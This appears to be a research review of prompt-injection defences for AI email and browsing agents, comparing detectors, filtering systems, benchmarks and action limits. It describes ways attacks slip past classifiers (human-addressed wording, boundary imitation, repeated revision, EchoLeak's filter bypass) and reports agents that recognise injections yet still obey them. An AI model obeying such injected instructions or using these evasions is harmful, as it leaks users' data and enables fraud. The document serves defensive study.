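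Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The operator then chooses a lower threshold to send emails to a reviewer, or a higher one to block an action or ask the user to confirm it.

At the lower threshold, the researchers' detector caught all 1,272 attacks in a synthetic collection from NVIDIA but flagged 28% of the harmless NotInject sentences. At the strict threshold, it flagged about 2% of those sentences but caught only 2.33% of the attacks. GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge with no extra training, caught 75% of the attacks and flagged 1.5% of the harmless sentences. The detector runs locally and doesn't need a language model for each email, but the judge did far better on these attacks.

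The comparison with the user's request helped most on BIPIA. The researchers report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

At the strict threshold, adding the context checks raised F1 on BIPIA from 0.183 to 0.732. But F1 is a poor measure of false alarms when most of the texts are attacks. The full BIPIA collection has 175,000 attacks and 1,200 harmless texts, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.997.

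The researchers also argue that later stages are easier to predict, but their evidence depends on the metric. When they trained on the contest's first phase and tested on its second, F1 was 0.939 for predicting whether a triggered email tool had the attacker's recipient, but 0.053 for predicting whether an undetected email would trigger the tool at all. By AUROC, the recipient was harder to predict than the trigger, at 0.625 versus 0.704. F1 was high for the recipient mainly because most triggered calls had the attacker's recipient. An application doesn't need to predict the recipient, since it can read the address and compare it with what the user requested.

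The study has no separate results for human-addressed emails, but two findings suggest they could be a problem. "Please" was among the words that most strongly lowered the risk score, and attackers with knowledge of the model could hide attacks by repeating such words. In a sample of errors in predicting which second-phase emails would fully succeed, 44% were missed attacks that imitated the boundary between messages. Many of these attacks looked like ordinary meeting confirmations.

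### Removing only the instructions meant for an AI

The system in *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) deletes instructions aimed at an AI from a suspicious email and passes on the rest, instead of blocking the whole email. The researchers had GPT-4 mark such instructions in ordinary training texts and told it not to mark sentences clearly directed at a person. They then trained a small model to decide, token by token, what to remove.

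This preserves much more of the agent's usefulness than blocking does. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, a version with extra training data cut the attack success rate from 35% to 3%. Without an attack, the agent completed 77% of its tasks with this defence and 69% with no defence. A detector that blocked whole texts stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 7% of its tasks.

By design, the rule would leave a human-addressed injection in place. In one of the researchers' training examples, a letter instructs its recipient, John, to post his application, pay into the sender's bank account and email the receipt. The researchers keep those instructions and mark only a later note to an email assistant for removal. If John's assistant could make payments, the payment instruction could also be an attack.

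In practice the system removes more than explicit mentions of an AI. It cut the success rate of BIPIA's email attacks, which usually address nobody in particular, from 69% to 6%. GPT-4 had also been told to mark short, bare commands, so the model may have learned to treat an instruction as meant for an AI unless the text clearly addresses a person. An attacker who greets an employee by name would then be more likely to succeed than one who only inserts a command. Matched pairs would test this well, because the system should delete the request in one version and keep it in the other.

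Das and colleagues asked human attackers to beat the system, showing them which parts of each email it had removed and letting them revise and resubmit. Only one of 360 submissions succeeded by disguising its instructions as compliance rules. The researchers conclude that attacks without explicit AI instructions are possible but much more constrained. That submission still named the email agent, so it wasn't addressed to a person. *PARSE* (2026), a study of agents that read professional documents, notes that nobody has tested this kind of filter on attacks disguised as ordinary professional text.

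Extending the rule to every instruction would close the gap but make the assistant much less useful. A user who asked for a summary of John's letter would no longer learn that a payment was due.

### Models that recognise an injection and still follow it

*BrowseSafe++*, a benchmark from Perplexity and Purdue University, contains 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether an injection is present. Most of the injections came from real websites. The researchers asked sixteen models to classify the 9,175 pairs set aside for testing, and trained a much smaller detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on the remaining pairs.

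The table gives results for pages in HTML. The share of attacks caught follows from the reported accuracy and false-positive rates.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |

Across HTML and two other text formats, most of the strong models flagged 12–28% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4–5%, but it missed more attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate rose to 7.4% when pages were in Markdown.

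The small detector benefited from how the researchers trained it. Let f(x⁺) be its score for a page with an injection and f(x⁻) its score for the clean copy. As well as penalising wrong classifications, training added the penalty

λ × log(1 + e^(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and m is the desired gap between the two scores. The penalty shrinks as the attacked page's score rises above its twin's. Since the pages otherwise match, the detector gains little from learning which topics or layouts are common in attacks.

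The same method could train a detector on human-addressed attack emails and closely matched harmless ones, but these results don't show how well it would work. The researchers found candidate pages with an existing injection classifier and a set of text patterns, then kept those that a panel of language models judged to contain an injection. This process could easily have left out an attack that looked like a normal message to a person. The benchmark also doesn't label whom each injection addresses.

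In a separate test, fifteen of the models acted as agents and carried out a task on each attacked page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2%.

A model's detection score is therefore a poor guide to whether the model is safe to use as an agent. On the same page format, the fifteen models detected an average of about 79% of attacks, only slightly more than the 74% they detected on pages where they had obeyed the attacker. The comparison is rough because the 79% gives each model equal weight, whereas the 74% depends more on models that often obeyed. A company that wants to know how often its assistant obeys injections has to test it on real tasks.

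The result also gives a reason to run detection as a separate step. An application that first asked each model to classify the page, and blocked the pages the model flagged, would have stopped 74% of these failures. It would also have blocked many harmless pages.

### Limits that don't depend on recognising the attack

An application can also limit what an assistant does after a classifier misses an attack. A deterministic limit is a rule that gives the same result every time, such as never loading an image from an outside address. If the rule applies to the action, an attacker can't get around it by rewording the request to address a human reader.

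Microsoft combines its classifiers with permissions, user consent, and blocks on the routes by which data could leave, but each of these has a weakness. Copilot's permissions kept it from opening anything its user couldn't, but EchoLeak needed only the user's own access. An administrator could narrow that access, but Copilot could then no longer give answers that depend on the missing files.

Blocking the routes by which data can leave is more direct, but EchoLeak bypassed both Copilot's link filter and the page's rules on loading images. A fixed rule reliably covers only the cases its designers anticipated, and each extra restriction also blocks some legitimate links and images.

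User consent relies on a person to spot the problem. In the example from Bhatt and colleagues, Alice approved a reply proposing 7 May without realising that the date revealed the project's revenue. Frequent requests for approval also make people less careful. If 1,000 employees each confirmed 20 actions a day and one of the 20,000 actions was an attack, the other 19,999 would be routine. Asking only about unusual recipients or sensitive files would reduce the number of requests, but the application would then need rules to identify them.

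Some research systems, such as CaMeL, build stricter limits into the agent. CaMeL uses the user's request to determine which steps the agent should take and where data may go. Wang and colleagues describe its rule for sending email, which requires that the recipient come from the user and that every recipient be allowed to read the contents. If a user asks for a summary and an outsider's email requests a contract, the system refuses to send the contract, however the request is worded, because the outsider's address didn't come from the user.

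Such rules miss attacks that leave the recipients and data unchanged. For example, an attacker could get the assistant to add a phishing advertisement to an email the user wanted to send. The rules also suit fixed tasks better than open-ended ones, where the agent has to learn from outside text what to do next. Das and colleagues report that CaMeL completes 67–77% of tasks securely.

### The dispute over what classifiers are for

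Microsoft treats its classifier as a probabilistic layer that will sometimes fail. It can still remove known attacks before they reach the model, and other layers are meant to limit the damage from the rest. It also raises false alarms, which matter more now that Defender quarantines suspicious email before it reaches the mailbox. Microsoft hasn't published its false alarm rate, so customers can't tell how much legitimate mail they will lose.

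OpenAI puts much less weight on filtering inputs. It argues that well-developed attacks usually get through, because a filter often lacks the context to recognise them, and that developers should design systems so that a successful attack does little harm. *BrowseSafe++* shows why it is risky to rely on the model itself to resist attacks. In tests of seven agents with no input filter, the original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, but after up to 64 attempts per task, revised versions succeeded on 31–95%, depending on the model.

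Limiting actions makes an agent slower and less useful for unattended work, because it must stop before it shares data or makes a purchase. A ban on unapproved actions also wouldn't stop a misleading summary, which attackers achieved more easily. Against Claude Sonnet 5, revised attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded on 41% of tasks, while those that had to change something in the application succeeded on 8%. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 81% and 29%.

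Simon Willison doubts that anyone can rely on these filters, because the model still receives trusted and untrusted text together. An operator who agreed would have to assume that any outside email could take control of the assistant, and set its permissions accordingly. This is the most cautious policy, but it rules out much of what makes an email assistant attractive, such as acting on a customer's request without supervision.

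Aim Labs and Biswas see more room to improve detection. Aim would look for LLM scope violations, an approach that targets the harm in EchoLeak more precisely than searching for suspicious wording. But without enough context, such a detector would flag many legitimate requests for company data, and Aim hasn't published error rates.

Biswas suggests training the small classifiers to recognise that someone has inserted an instruction, whether or not it sounds harmful, and penalising them more for confident misses. Moving the threshold won't fix these classifiers. Even on harmful injections, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 68% when its threshold allowed false alarms on only 1% of clean documents. Biswas says the Qwen judge mainly needs a threshold suited to documents.

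The proposed training could easily produce too many false alarms. The standard probes that Kale and Vishwanath tested flagged most harmless instructions to people, which are common in business email. Penalising confident misses would also raise a classifier's scores for ambiguous messages. Adding harmless requests to the training data might control both problems, as it partly did for those probes, but the total variation bound still applies where an attack and a genuine request use the same words.

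The LLMail-Inject contest offers some evidence on whether a weak filter is worth keeping. Fewer teams beat the combined defences, which included Prompt Shield, than beat the language-model judge alone, but the combination flagged twice as many ordinary business emails as the judge did. The organisers didn't report what each defence, including Prompt Shield, added to the total.
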